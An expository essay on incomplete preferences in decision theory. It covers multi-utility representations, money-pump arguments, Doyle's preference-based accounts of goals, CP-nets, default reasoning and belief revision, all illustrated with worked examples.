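Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents whose preferences are incomplete. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. People violate the others too, but he found this one hard to accept even as a norm. Some comparisons concern situations that the agent will never face, and others are too complex for her to trust her intuition. She might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed. She might still decline to say at exactly what probability her preference changes. Aumann doubted that she had to decide in order to be rational.

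The cocoa drinker also violates the usual form of continuity in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, since no mixture of coffee and tea is exactly as good for her as cocoa. A theory that allows gaps therefore needs a different version of the axiom. Roughly, if she weakly prefers p to q after any adjustment of their probabilities, however small, she also weakly prefers p to q without the adjustment. The axiom's exact form can affect which theorems hold. Aumann (1964) corrected his own earlier paper, reporting that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences, or if one strengthens the assumption used in place of continuity.

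Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replaced the single utility function with a set of them. According to their theorem, if an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable continuity axiom, there is a set U of utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

If one function in U gives the first of two lotteries a higher expected utility and another function gives the second a higher one, the agent has not ranked them. If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. Dubra and colleagues prove the result for any set of prizes that forms a compact metric space, which includes any finite list of prizes.

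The idea behind the proof is geometrical. We can treat each lottery as a list of probabilities and subtract q from p to get the change involved in moving from q to p. Independence implies that whether the agent welcomes the move depends only on the direction of this change. Together with transitivity, it also implies that if she welcomes two changes, she welcomes their sum. The welcome changes therefore form a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the overlap of some collection of half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each half-space contains exactly the changes that don't lower expected utility according to some utility function. If the agent's preferences are complete, she weakly welcomes every change or its reverse. The cone is then a single half-space (or the whole space, if she is indifferent to everything),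 so one utility function is enough.

Suppose Ruth cannot decide how much weight to give security relative to music, and we represent her preferences with two utility functions, u₁ and u₂.

| Option | u₁ (mostly security) | u₂ (mostly music) |
|---|---|---|
| School | 6 | 2 |
| School with the raise | 7 | 3 |
| Orchestra | 4 | 8 |

Both functions rank the better-paid school job above the original one, so she prefers it. Only one function ranks the orchestra above the two versions of the school job, so the orchestra is unranked against each of them. This is the pattern in the small-improvement test.

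We can also work out preferences she has never expressed. Suppose she can have the original school job for certain, or a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the better-paid school job and a one-quarter chance of the orchestra. The lottery has an expected utility of 6.25 under u₁ and 4.25 under u₂, while the original job has 6 and 2. She should therefore take the lottery, even though she cannot rank the orchestra against the original job. If the chance of the orchestra rises to a half, the lottery's expected utility under u₁ falls to 5.5, below the original job's 6, but it is still higher than the job's under u₂, so the two options are unranked.

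Each of the agent's options therefore has several numbers. Aumann's approach used a single function that always gives a higher number to the option she prefers. The sum of u₁ and u₂ is an example, and it gives the original school job 8, the better-paid one 10 and the orchestra 12. A higher total doesn't always mean that Ruth prefers an option, since she does not prefer the orchestra to the better-paid school job.

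The utility functions also remain nearly unique, though in a more complicated sense. We can rescale or shift u₁ and u₂ separately without affecting any comparison. We can also add their average to the set, because if p scores at least as high as q on both functions, it does on the average too. Two sets of functions represent the same preferences exactly when scaling, shifting, adding and taking limits generates the same functions from both. But most questions about how much better one option is than another no longer have a single answer. Suppose someone's set contains one function equal to the amount of money and another equal to its square root. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $50 to her on the first and $25 on the second. She prefers any sure amount above $50 to the lottery, and the lottery to any sure amount below $25, but she doesn't rank the lottery against the amounts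 in between. Karni and Vierø use the width of this range, here $25, to measure how incomplete her tastes are at that lottery.

One way to represent preferences is to give each option an interval of utilities and say that the agent prefers one option to another when its whole interval is higher. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) shows that such intervals can represent incomplete preferences, but only with further axioms. Ruth's case illustrates why intervals are not always enough. Suppose the orchestra offers a $500 raise too, and neither raise makes her prefer one job to the other. Each job with a raise must have an interval wholly above that of the same job without one. One of these two higher intervals starts at least as high as the other. If it belongs to the orchestra, it also lies wholly above the interval for the school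 without a raise, so Ruth would have to prefer the orchestra with a raise to the school without one. If it belongs to the school, she would have to prefer the school with a raise to the orchestra without one, but she has neither preference. A set of utility functions can represent her attitude because it records where the standards disagree, which the ends of an interval do not.

### Choosing across a gap

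Ruth can have gaps in her preferences even though she has to take a job. Her choice would guarantee that she prefers the job she takes only if preferences were nothing more than choices. On the mental reading, she can take the orchestra job without judging it at least as good as the school job. Even on the behavioural reading, her choices may fail to reveal a complete ranking. Suppose she chooses the original school job over the orchestra, and on another occasion chooses the orchestra over the better-paid school job. A complete and transitive ranking that fitted both choices would put the original school job at least as high as the better-paid one, which she has never believed and would never choose. If we allow a gap between the orchestra and the school jobs, neither choice is a mistake.

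The theory is therefore harder to refute, but some choices would still count against it. If Ruth took the original school job when the better-paid one was on offer, or turned down the lottery that both functions favour, she would refute the claim that u₁ and u₂ represent her.

Because preference is transitive, any finite menu still contains at least one option to which the agent prefers no other. If there are several such options, she need not find them equally good. Of the three jobs in the table, Ruth can reject the original school job, which leaves the other two. Suppose she can also teach private lessons, which have a utility of 5 according to both functions. The lessons are unranked against both the orchestra and the better-paid school job, so she cannot reject them either. But if she could toss a coin to choose between those two jobs, the toss would have an expected utility of 5.5 according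 to both functions. She would therefore prefer the toss to the lessons, although she prefers neither job to them. An economist who compares only the jobs will allow Ruth to choose the lessons, but would reject that choice if she could also toss a coin.

Gaps can come from uncertain beliefs as well as from conflicting tastes. Suppose an investor cares only about expected money and is considering a bet that pays $100 if a new drug passes its trial. She thinks the chance of success is somewhere between 40% and 60% but cannot say where. The bet is worth $40 at one end of the range and $60 at the other. She prefers to buy it if the price is below $40 and prefers not to if it is above $60, but her preferences have a gap at prices from $40 to $60. Karni and Vierø prove that we can measure the width of an agent's range of probabilities from her attitudes to such bets, whatever the prizes and her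 attitude to risk, if a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions represent her preferences.

The economist Truman Bewley studied agents like the investor, who have one utility function and a set of probabilities. He proposed that they keep the status quo unless they strictly prefer an alternative, so they keep it when they can't compare the two. At a price of $50, the investor will not buy the bet if she doesn't have it, and will not sell it if she does. Someone who was indifferent at $50 would buy at $49 and sell at $51, but the investor doesn't trade until the price leaves the range from $40 to $60. In a simple model of portfolio choice, Karni and Vierø find that more incomplete preferences lead to more inertia when prices change, and to a wider range of portfolios that an economist who knows the preferences must regard as possible.

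Bewley's rule makes the agent more predictable, but the prediction depends on her starting point, which is not part of her preferences. The rule doesn't help Ruth choose if she is unemployed and has to accept one of two offers by Friday.

Gaps in both an agent's tastes and her beliefs can also make the two harder to tell apart. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms represent the agent's preferences by a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. At least one member of the set must separate into a probability and a utility function that doesn't depend on the state, but Nau needed a stronger axiom to guarantee this for every member. In Savage's theory, a complete ranking of acts is enough to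 separate what the agent expects from what she wants.

### Trading down

Suppose Ruth has accepted the better-paid school job when the orchestra asks her to come after all. She has no preference between the two, so she may agree. The school then asks her to return, but at the original salary. She has no preference between the orchestra and this offer either, so she may agree again. She now has the job she started with, but earns $500 a year less. An agent with a complete ranking would never do this, and some people conclude that rationality requires completeness.

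The argument resembles a better-known one against cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay 10 cents to exchange any of these stamps for one she prefers. A dealer can give her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with her original stamp and 30 cents less. She wants each exchange, so she loses money by following her preferences. Ruth, however, can avoid her loss by refusing one move, because her preferences don't require her to make either of the two moves they permit.

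Ruth could follow Bewley's rule and move only to a job she strictly prefers. Since strict preference is transitive, any job she moves to will then be better than the one she started with. But the rule can make her miss improvements. Suppose she has the original school job, and the school would offer her the raise to win her back if she left for the orchestra. She doesn't prefer the orchestra, so she stays and never gets the raise. If she knew about both moves in advance, she could do better by comparing whole plans, because she prefers the better-paid school job she would get by leaving and returning to the job she has now. Similarly, if she had foreseen the moves that led to her earlier loss, she would not have planned to make both.

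If she doesn't know which jobs she will be offered later, she can still remember the ones she has given up and refuse any job that is worse than one she could have kept. After leaving the better-paid school job for the orchestra, she would turn down the original, lower-paid school job. Unlike Bewley's rule, this one lets her make the first move, but she can follow it only if she has a record of her past options.

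A defender of completeness may reply that if Ruth refuses to trade down, she is behaving as though she had a complete ranking all along. Someone who saw her choose the orchestra over both versions of the school job would conclude that she ranked it first, as u₂ does. But if she had stayed at the school, her behaviour would have fitted u₁ instead, and her preferences did not settle in advance which she would choose. The objection does show that preferences with gaps cannot by themselves guide an agent through a series of choices. She also needs a plan, a memory or a bias towards the status quo, whereas with a complete ranking she can compare the options in front of her and ignore the rest.

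### A mind with only goals

Traditionally, many planning programs have had only goals, which are conditions they try to bring about. A goal divides the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that don't, which is too crude if the program can't satisfy all its goals at once. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) set out to define goals in terms of preferences, without assuming that the preferences are complete.

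Suppose an agent looking for a flat has two goals, that it is near work and that it is quiet. On the simplest definition of a goal, she weakly prefers every flat near work to every flat that isn't, and every quiet flat to every noisy one. The first goal then implies that a noisy flat near work is at least as good for her as a quiet flat far away, and the second implies that the quiet flat is at least as good as the noisy one. She must therefore be indifferent between them, no matter how near the first is or how quiet the second is.

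The result is stranger when she has more goals. Suppose she also wants a balcony (r). Take a flat that is near work but noisy, with no balcony.

1. By goal p, it is at least as good as a quiet flat with a balcony that is far from work.
2. By goal r, that flat is at least as good as one that is near work and quiet but has no balcony.
3. By transitivity, the flat she started with is at least as good as one that differs from it only in being quiet.

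She gains nothing from quiet, although it is one of her goals. Doyle and colleagues prove that any agent with such goals can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure.

They therefore define a goal as a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal (*ceteris paribus*). More exactly, p is a goal if, whenever two possible worlds differ only in the facts that determine whether p is true, she weakly prefers the world in which p is true. She no longer has to prefer every flat near work to every distant flat, only to distant flats that are otherwise similar.

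With just the two goals p and q, there are four possible worlds, and the goals imply four comparisons:

- By goal p, near and quiet is at least as good as far and quiet.
- By goal p, near and noisy is at least as good as far and noisy.
- By goal q, near and quiet is at least as good as near and noisy.
- By goal q, far and quiet is at least as good as far and noisy.

By transitivity, near and quiet is also at least as good as far and noisy. So the flat that satisfies both goals is at the top, the one that satisfies neither is at the bottom, and the other two are between them. No comparison connects the middle two, because each satisfies a goal that the other doesn't. Doyle and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any number of independent goals. A world is at least as good as any other we can reach from it by making some of its satisfied goals false. If two worlds are not related in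 this way, the goals are compatible with a strict preference for either.

The proportion of unranked pairs grows quickly with the number of goals. With two goals, only one of the six pairs of worlds is unranked. With ten goals, there are 1,024 worlds and 523,776 pairs, about 89% of which are unranked.

Whether a condition is a goal can also depend on what else the agent knows. Doyle and colleagues imagine someone who prefers to stay out of the rain, prefers to wear a raincoat if she is in the rain, and prefers not to wear one if she isn't. Staying out of the rain is a goal, but neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it off is, because each is better in some circumstances and worse in others. If we consider only worlds in which she is in the rain, wearing the raincoat becomes a goal. Her preferences over the possible worlds haven't changed, so new information can explain the change in her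 goals.

The definition also casts doubt on a common planning method, which is to divide a complex goal into simpler ones. Suppose someone would rather buy a pair of shoes than nothing, and would rather buy nothing than a single shoe. Buying both shoes is a goal, but buying the left shoe is not, because she would rather not have it without the right one. A program that divided her goal in two, bought the left shoe and then ran out of money would leave her worse off than if it had done nothing. Doyle and colleagues find conditions under which one can safely combine goals, but dividing a goal into parts is not valid in general.

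### Why stated goals are partial

Qualitative decision theory is the study of how to make good decisions from partial and mostly non-numerical information about preferences and probabilities. Doyle and other researchers in the field illustrate the need for it with a man who tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. The man dislikes every version of this plan that the planner describes. He can't give a good reason for choosing 60, and finds he has much stronger reasons to keep his salary and benefits. He also learns that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied. He puts the question off for at least five years and decides to try to enjoy his work more in the meantime.

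If we read his original statement as a ceteris paribus preference, he would rather retire at 60 than later if his income, health and daily life were the same either way. But retiring at 60 would change all of these, so the planner can't infer from his goal whether he should do it. She would need to know how much income he would give up for an extra year of freedom, and he may never have considered this. Some of the preferences he finally acts on may not have existed before the conversation, so it would be a mistake to treat his opening remark as part of a complete ranking that she only has to uncover.

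Much less of the economic theory applies to an agent that has only goals than to Ruth. The logic of relative desire assigns no numbers to worlds. We could count how many goals each world satisfies, but this would add comparisons that the agent has not made, such as that any two goals are better than any one. Her goals don't determine even the order of the worlds, so they don't determine a nearly unique set of numbers, or whether satisfying one goal for certain is better than an even chance of satisfying two. She still always has an option to which she prefers no other, but she may have a great many. If her menu contains every world that satisfies exactly five of her ten goals, none of those 252 worlds is better than any other by her goals.

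A person choosing a flat could still act against her goals. If she strictly prefers quiet and takes a noisy flat when she could have had an otherwise identical quiet one, she violates that preference. But flats are almost never otherwise identical, so she can nearly always point to some other difference to explain her choice, unless we have agreed beforehand on which differences count.

### Conditional preferences

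A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a compact way to record ceteris paribus preferences that depend on circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), it consists of variables, each with a finite number of values, and arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means the agent's preferences about the second depend on the value of the first. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

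For the raincoat example, we need two variables and one arrow, from the weather to the coat.

| Variable | Circumstance | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Any | Dry over wet |
| Coat | Dry | No coat over coat |
| Coat | Wet | Coat over no coat |

Each row compares outcomes that differ in only one variable. Together, the rows rank all four outcomes, unlike the four flats. From best to worst, the outcomes are being dry without a coat, dry with a coat, wet with a coat, and wet without a coat. The extra comparison comes from the first row, since someone in a coat would still rather be dry. Adding a variable unrelated to the others, such as what she has for lunch, would create gaps in the ranking again.

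A network can save a lot of space. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 1,048,576 outcomes, but if each variable depends on at most two others, the tables need at most 80 rows. The best outcome is also easy to find if the arrows don't form a loop. We start with the variables that depend on nothing, give each its preferred value, then work along the arrows. In the example, we choose dry weather and then no coat.

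Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder. To show that one is better, we have to find a chain that leads to it from the other, in which each step changes one variable and improves the outcome according to the tables. For example, an agent who is wet without a coat can put on a coat and then get out of the rain. If she then takes the coat off, she improves her situation again and returns the coat variable to its original value. Because variables can change back, a chain may have more steps than there are variables, and a search may have to consider an enormous number of intermediate outcomes. In 2008 Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, including those with loops, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast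 method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one. For networks without loops, the comparison is still NP-hard in general, so a fast method is unlikely there too, though the comparison is easy for some simple shapes of network.

An agent with preferences of this form might therefore prefer one outcome to another and be unable to work out that she does. This matters when the best outcome is unavailable and she has to choose between two others. If the network has no loops, she can still avoid choosing the worse one. She looks for a variable on which the two outcomes differ even though they agree on everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. The outcome with the less preferred value for that variable cannot be the better one, because no series of improvements can return the variable to that value while everything it depends on stays the same. She can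 safely choose the other outcome without finding out whether she prefers it or her preferences leave the two unranked.

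## Can preferences govern what a mind believes and infers?

The agents described so far rank things like flats and jobs. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, also applied preference to how an agent thinks. He argued that reasoning is an activity, so we can ask whether an inference was worth making as well as whether it was valid. Whether it was worth making depends on more than the agent's beliefs, since two agents with the same beliefs might reason intelligently or stupidly depending on what they want.

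Doyle proposes that expected utility should determine whether an agent adopts an assumption, or a rule for making assumptions. Doyle also proposes that such a rule is itself a preference, which ranks the sets of conclusions the agent might hold. These proposals are easy to confuse, but an engineer could accept either without the other. She might install a rule because it saves time, but think of it as just an instruction to the machine. Or she might think of every rule as a ranking of conclusions, including rules that nobody had a good reason to install.

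### Assuming that the car works

In *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, Doyle (1988) illustrates the use of expected utility with his morning routine. He packs his notebooks into the car and starts it without first checking that it works. Let b be the benefit if the car starts, c the effort of packing and starting it, and C the much greater effort of checking the engine, the electrical system and so on.

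| | Car works | Car doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it works | b − c | −c − C |
| Doubt it and check first | b − C | −C |

If he wrongly assumes that the car works, he has packed for nothing and still has to check it. Let p be the probability that it works. The expected utilities are:

- Assuming: p(b − c) + (1 − p)(−c − C) = pb − c − (1 − p)C
- Doubting: p(b − C) + (1 − p)(−C) = pb − C

The first exceeds the second by pC − c, so he should assume the car works when pC > c. The benefit b makes no difference, because he gets to work in a working car either way. If C = 20 and c = 1, he should assume the car works whenever p is above 0.05.

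Doyle's table omits the effort of packing when he checks the car first and finds that it works. If we include it, the condition becomes p > c/(C + c), which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.048. The correction matters more if packing is hard work. If he has to load the car for a month's camping, and c is 15, Doyle's condition gives a threshold of 0.75 and the corrected one gives about 0.43. Under either condition, a 10% chance that the car works justifies the assumption before a day at the office but not before the camping trip.

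Doyle credits the idea to the philosopher William James, who argued in 1897 that it is often better to take a position and risk error than to take none. An older example is Pascal's wager, in which a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only a few finite pleasures if God doesn't exist. If there is any chance that God exists, belief has the higher expected utility. Unlike the car example, the wager relies on infinite happiness, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so it does not fit their theory.

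Two simpler policies would avoid this calculation. An agent might assume whatever is probable enough, without considering what the assumption is worth. Doyle objects that tautologies, such as "it is raining or it isn't", are certain to be true but generally worthless as beliefs, and an agent who followed this policy would fill her mind with them. She would also miss some useful assumptions that are probably false. For example, someone who asks a soldier for directions and can't read the insignia of rank should assume the soldier is a colonel. Most soldiers have a lower rank, but the mistake will flatter the soldier and make him more eager to help. The other policy is to assume whatever would be useful enough, without considering how likely it is to be true, which Doyle points out is wishful thinking.

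Artificial intelligence researchers are usually more interested in rules than in single assumptions. A designer can decide once that a program should assume cars work, so the program need not reconsider the assumption every morning. But designers seldom know a rule's benefits and drawbacks precisely. According to Doyle, they mostly have to guess at them and find good rules by trial and error.

### When thinking is worth the time

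Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, complains that automated reasoners work the same way whatever the subject, and so waste effort on worthless inferences while missing obvious ones. One remedy is rational metareasoning, which other researchers developed in detail. It treats a computation as an act whose value is the expected improvement in what the agent does afterwards. The agent should carry out the computation if this value is greater than the value of the time it takes.

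Suppose a driver has two routes to an appointment. Route A takes 30 minutes. Route B has many short stages that she hasn't added up, and she thinks it is equally likely to take 20 minutes or 44. Her average for B is 32 minutes, so without further thought she would take A. If she spends a minute adding up the stages, she will take B if it turns out to take 20 minutes and A otherwise. Her journey then averages 25 minutes, or 26 including the arithmetic, so thinking saves her 4 minutes on average. If she had known that B would take either 31 or 33 minutes, she would have taken A whatever the answer, and the arithmetic would have wasted a minute.

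An agent who fits the economic ideal would never need to do this, because she would already know everything that follows from her beliefs, including the sum of the stages. Computation is therefore useful only to agents who fall short of that ideal.

Deciding whether to do the arithmetic also takes the driver time, and she could ask whether that decision is worth making. If she asked this about every such decision, she would never set off. Doyle says that designers normally prefer procedures that produce good choices without explicitly comparing the alternatives. The driver might have a habit of adding up the stages when two routes look close. The habit stops the regress, and it can be a good one even if she has never thought about why.

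Preferences have less influence in metareasoning than in Doyle's car example. The driver asks how long route B takes because she wants to arrive early, but that wish does not affect the answer. In Doyle's example, his wish to avoid a tedious check leads him to assume that the car works.

### A rule as a ranking of conclusions

*Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1994) uses a standard example of default reasoning. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, but not if she also hears that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

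Let a be "Tweety is a bird", b "Tweety is a penguin" and c "Tweety flies". The rule is then "a without b gives c". In Doyle's 1988 analysis, such a rule expresses an intention, which determines which sets of conclusions are legal, and a preference among them. A set is legal if it lacks a, contains b, or contains c. There are eight possible sets if we leave out the rule itself.

| Set of conclusions | Legal? | Status of the rule |
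|---|---|---|
| ∅, {b}, {c}, {b, c} | Yes | Doesn't apply, because a is absent |
| {a} | No | Requires c, which is absent |
| {a, c} | Yes | Valid |
| {a, b}, {a, b, c} | Yes | Defeated, because b is present |

The intention alone is too weak. Someone who believes only that Tweety is a bird holds the illegal set {a}. She can make it legal by concluding that Tweety flies, but also by concluding, for no reason, that Tweety is a penguin. Doyle therefore adds that she prefers sets in which the rule is valid (those that contain a but not b) to sets in which it is defeated (those that contain both). So she prefers {a, c} to {a, b} and to {a, b, c}. He calls this preference constitutive because it concerns the agent's own makeup.

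This preference ranks only 2 of the 21 pairs of legal sets. Doyle calls the sets in the other pairs indifferent, but many of these pairs are gaps, like Ruth's choice between the school and the orchestra. The rule does not rank the empty set against {a, c} or against {a, b}. If the agent were indifferent in both cases, transitivity would make her indifferent between {a, c} and {a, b}, but she isn't.

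Suppose the agent is told that Tweety is a bird, so that her conclusions must include a. The legal sets are then {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. She prefers {a, c} to the others, so she concludes that Tweety flies. If she then sees that Tweety is a penguin, her conclusions must also include b, and only {a, b} and {a, b, c} remain. The rule is defeated in both and does not rank them, so it no longer requires her to believe that Tweety flies, but it doesn't require her to stop believing it either. Doyle needed a further principle to require her to stop. In the program he designed in the 1970s to keep track of reasons, every conclusion had to have a non-circular argument from valid reasons. The belief that Tweety flies no longer has one, so the program would drop it.

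This preference doesn't depend on how much the agent would like Tweety to fly. She also need not assign utilities to the three sets, so we can't infer from the rule how much better {a, c} is, or whether it would be worth the risk of ending up with {a, b}. When she has many rules, she must also combine their rankings, and Doyle doubts that any method of doing so is acceptable in every case.

### Ranking situations instead of beliefs

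In 1987 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a related theory in which preferences rank models, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Of the models in which her premises are true, a reasoner picks the most preferred ones and concludes whatever is true in all of those. Doyle calls these preferences semantical rather than mental because they compare possible situations, not sets of beliefs.

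Suppose a reasoner ranks four situations involving a bird, from the most normal to the least:

1. It flies and isn't a penguin.
2. It doesn't fly and isn't a penguin.
3. It is a penguin and doesn't fly.
4. It is a penguin and flies.

If she knows only that Tweety is a bird, the first situation is the most normal, and she concludes that Tweety flies. If she learns that Tweety is a penguin, the first two situations drop out, the third is the most normal of those left, and she concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. She draws both conclusions from the same ranking. From "a without b gives c" alone, she couldn't conclude anything about whether Tweety flies once she knows that Tweety is a penguin.

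In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proved a representation theorem for this kind of reasoning. They listed several rules that sensible default inference should obey, and showed that a pattern of inference obeys them exactly when some ranking of situations generates it. One of the rules is cautious monotonicity. If someone would conclude both that Tweety flies and that he has feathers, then learning that he has feathers should not make her give up the conclusion that he flies. Tweety has feathers in all the most normal situations, so learning this excludes none of them, and they remain the most normal. Similarly, a shopper with a consistent ranking doesn't change her choice when a shop runs out of something she wasn't going to buy.

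The theorem doesn't require the ranking to be complete, and it provides no utilities. Lehmann and Magidor later studied a stronger rule, rational monotonicity. Roughly, it requires a reasoner to keep her conclusions when she learns something she had no reason to think false. With this rule, the situations can be arranged in levels, so that any two are either ranked or on the same level. This is very close to the economist's complete and transitive ranking. *On rational preferences* works in the other direction, using representation theorems from default reasoning to study economic preference. It concludes that a single chain of alternatives determines all of a rational agent's preferences, and that one could use it to guess preferences she has not disclosed.

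Ranking situations by normality is different from ranking them by desirability. Someone who thinks that heavy rain normally floods her cellar ranks heavy rain with a flooded cellar above heavy rain with a dry one, although she would pay to avoid the flood. The mathematics of preference applies to her reasoning, but "preferred" here means only that she considers a situation first when she draws conclusions.

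### Giving up a belief

A mind also has to revise its beliefs. Suppose a historian believes that a letter was written in Paris and that it dates from 1850, then learns that the writer was never in Paris that year. She can no longer hold both beliefs, and logic doesn't tell her which to give up.

The best-known theory of such changes is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It assumes that an agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs, and it sets eight postulates for contraction, which is the removal of a belief. For example, contraction must remove the belief unless it is a tautology, and if the agent then adds the belief back, she must recover everything she lost. In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1991) explains how Gärdenfors and Makinson derived such contractions from an ordering of propositions by epistemic entrenchment,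 which is roughly how unwilling the agent is to give each one up.

Write x ≤ y if y is at least as entrenched as x. The ordering must be transitive, and it must satisfy two conditions that connect it with logic:

- Dominance: if x entails y, then x ≤ y, because the agent can't give up y and keep x.
- Conjunctiveness: either x ≤ (x and y) or y ≤ (x and y), because to give up a conjunction she must give up at least one of its parts.

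Two further conditions put propositions she doesn't believe at the bottom and only tautologies at the top.

Economists have to assume completeness, but here it follows from the other conditions. By conjunctiveness, either x or y is no more entrenched than "x and y". Suppose it is x. By dominance, "x and y" is no more entrenched than y, so by transitivity x ≤ y. If it is y, the same argument gives y ≤ x. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved a theorem about changes of belief that parallels the theorems about utility and choice. They showed that every entrenchment ordering yields a contraction that satisfies the postulates, and that every such contraction yields an entrenchment ordering.

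If the historian's belief about Paris is more entrenched, perhaps because the letter has a postmark, she keeps it and gives up her belief about the date. If the two beliefs are equally entrenched, she has to give up both, although she may still believe that at least one is true. Doyle thinks giving up both is a mistake by economic standards. A traveller who finds two holidays equally good does not stay at home, and Doyle sees no reason why the historian should not keep one belief. Either set of beliefs she could keep may be better than only the beliefs the two sets share.

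Doyle therefore reconstructs the theory with preferences over whole sets of beliefs. To give up x, the agent considers every subset of her present beliefs that doesn't entail x, and picks one that she ranks highest. She can then weigh things that a ranking of single beliefs can miss. Bernhard Nebel had adapted the AGM theory to finite lists of beliefs, in a version that can rank a list by its most valuable member. Suppose an agent has 1,001 beliefs of almost equal value, and has to give up either the most valuable one or all the others. Under Nebel's method, she would give up the other thousand to keep the most valuable one.

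An agent who chooses in Doyle's way always satisfies three of the AGM postulates: her new beliefs include all their own consequences, she adds no new beliefs, and she gives up x. She may violate the other five. For instance, the AGM theory requires her to change nothing if she doesn't already believe x, but she may still drop a belief y that she would rather not have.

Doyle also states that the agent satisfies all eight postulates if she thinks it better to believe more. His printed condition is that a consistent set of beliefs must be at least as good as any set it entails. This is slightly too weak, because an agent indifferent between all sets of beliefs would meet it and might give up everything. The result holds if she strictly prefers to believe more and breaks ties by a fixed order. The AGM theory therefore fits an agent who values every belief and loses as few as possible.

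People don't always value beliefs in this way. Doyle's example is Winston Smith in *1984*, who would be better off not knowing some facts about his world, because he can't hide his knowledge and will be tortured for it. Similarly, someone may most prefer to have solid proof that her spouse is unfaithful, which she could use in a divorce. Her second choice may be to have no suspicion at all, and her last to have a suspicion she can't prove.

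### Should evidence decide?

These examples suggest an objection to letting preferences influence beliefs at all. Suppose a friend offers a woman $1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even. The money gives her a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the number is even. Nor does Winston's fear of torture have any bearing on the facts about his world. If beliefs should be based on evidence, neither the money nor the fear should influence them.

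The car example avoids this objection because the probability p has to come from the driver's evidence about his car. If his wish to get to work could raise p, the calculation would favor whatever he wanted, and Doyle himself condemns wishful thinking. So the agent needs at least some degrees of belief that do not depend on her preferences.

The driver also probably doesn't believe what he assumes. If the car has a 10% chance of working, he should assume that it works, but he should bet against it at even odds. Doyle quotes the statistician John Tukey's distinction between deciding that something is so and deciding to act for the time being as if it were. The same distinction makes sense of the legal principle, also mentioned by Doyle, that we should assume people innocent until proven guilty. A juror can follow this principle without thinking that most defendants are innocent. On this reading,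 preferences affect what an agent takes for granted, while her evidence determines how likely she thinks it is. This makes the proposal much easier to accept, but it is then no longer about belief in the strict sense.

Default rules can respect evidence in two ways. An agent may adopt the rule that birds fly because most birds do, and when she sees that Tweety is a penguin, she has to believe it whatever she prefers. Doyle adds that likelihood is only one reason to adopt a default. Defaults can also apply to desires and intentions, and it makes little sense to ask how likely a desire is to be true.

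In belief revision the objection is harder to answer. We could require that an agent consider only sets of beliefs that her evidence permits, and let her choose among them according to her preferences. Winston would then have to keep his dangerous knowledge. The historian could still choose between Paris and 1850, but her evidence supports them equally, and if she printed one of them in a catalogue as fact, her readers could reasonably ask why she had rejected the other. If she has time to visit only one archive this week, she can take Paris for granted and go there. She has then adopted an assumption for a purpose, as the driver did, and if asked where the letter was written, she should still say that she doesn't know. Doyle's comparison with equally good holidays is therefore convincing for assumptions, but not for beliefs.

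### Beliefs that nobody chooses

The woman who was offered $1,000 also couldn't earn it if she tried, because people can't usually believe something just by deciding to. An economic preference determines choice, so a ranking of sets of beliefs would seem to have nothing to determine.

Some of the cases above involve choices. The driver can choose whether to pack before checking the car, and someone planning a journey can choose whether to add up the stages. But a person who hears that Tweety is a bird expects him to fly without choosing to.

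Doyle (1989), in *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, explains automatic inferences in terms of an agent's constitution, the set of restrictions on the mental states she can be in. Suppose her constitution requires her to hold one belief exactly when she lacks another. If she acquires the second, she loses the first, whether or not she meant to and whether or not losing it is worthwhile at the time. Such a restriction can still serve her purposes. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be unable to resist the Sirens, and an agent or her designer can similarly choose some of the restrictions on her mind so that she automatically draws conclusions she might otherwise wrongly reconsider in the moment.

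A more direct reply is that a constitutive preference describes how a mind is organised, so nobody needs to act on it. Doyle's definition is close to this. He says that an agent always or automatically satisfies her constitutive preferences, and that a program can have preferences without representing them explicitly. On this view, someone who expects Tweety to fly prefers {a, c} simply because her mind settles there when nothing prevents it.

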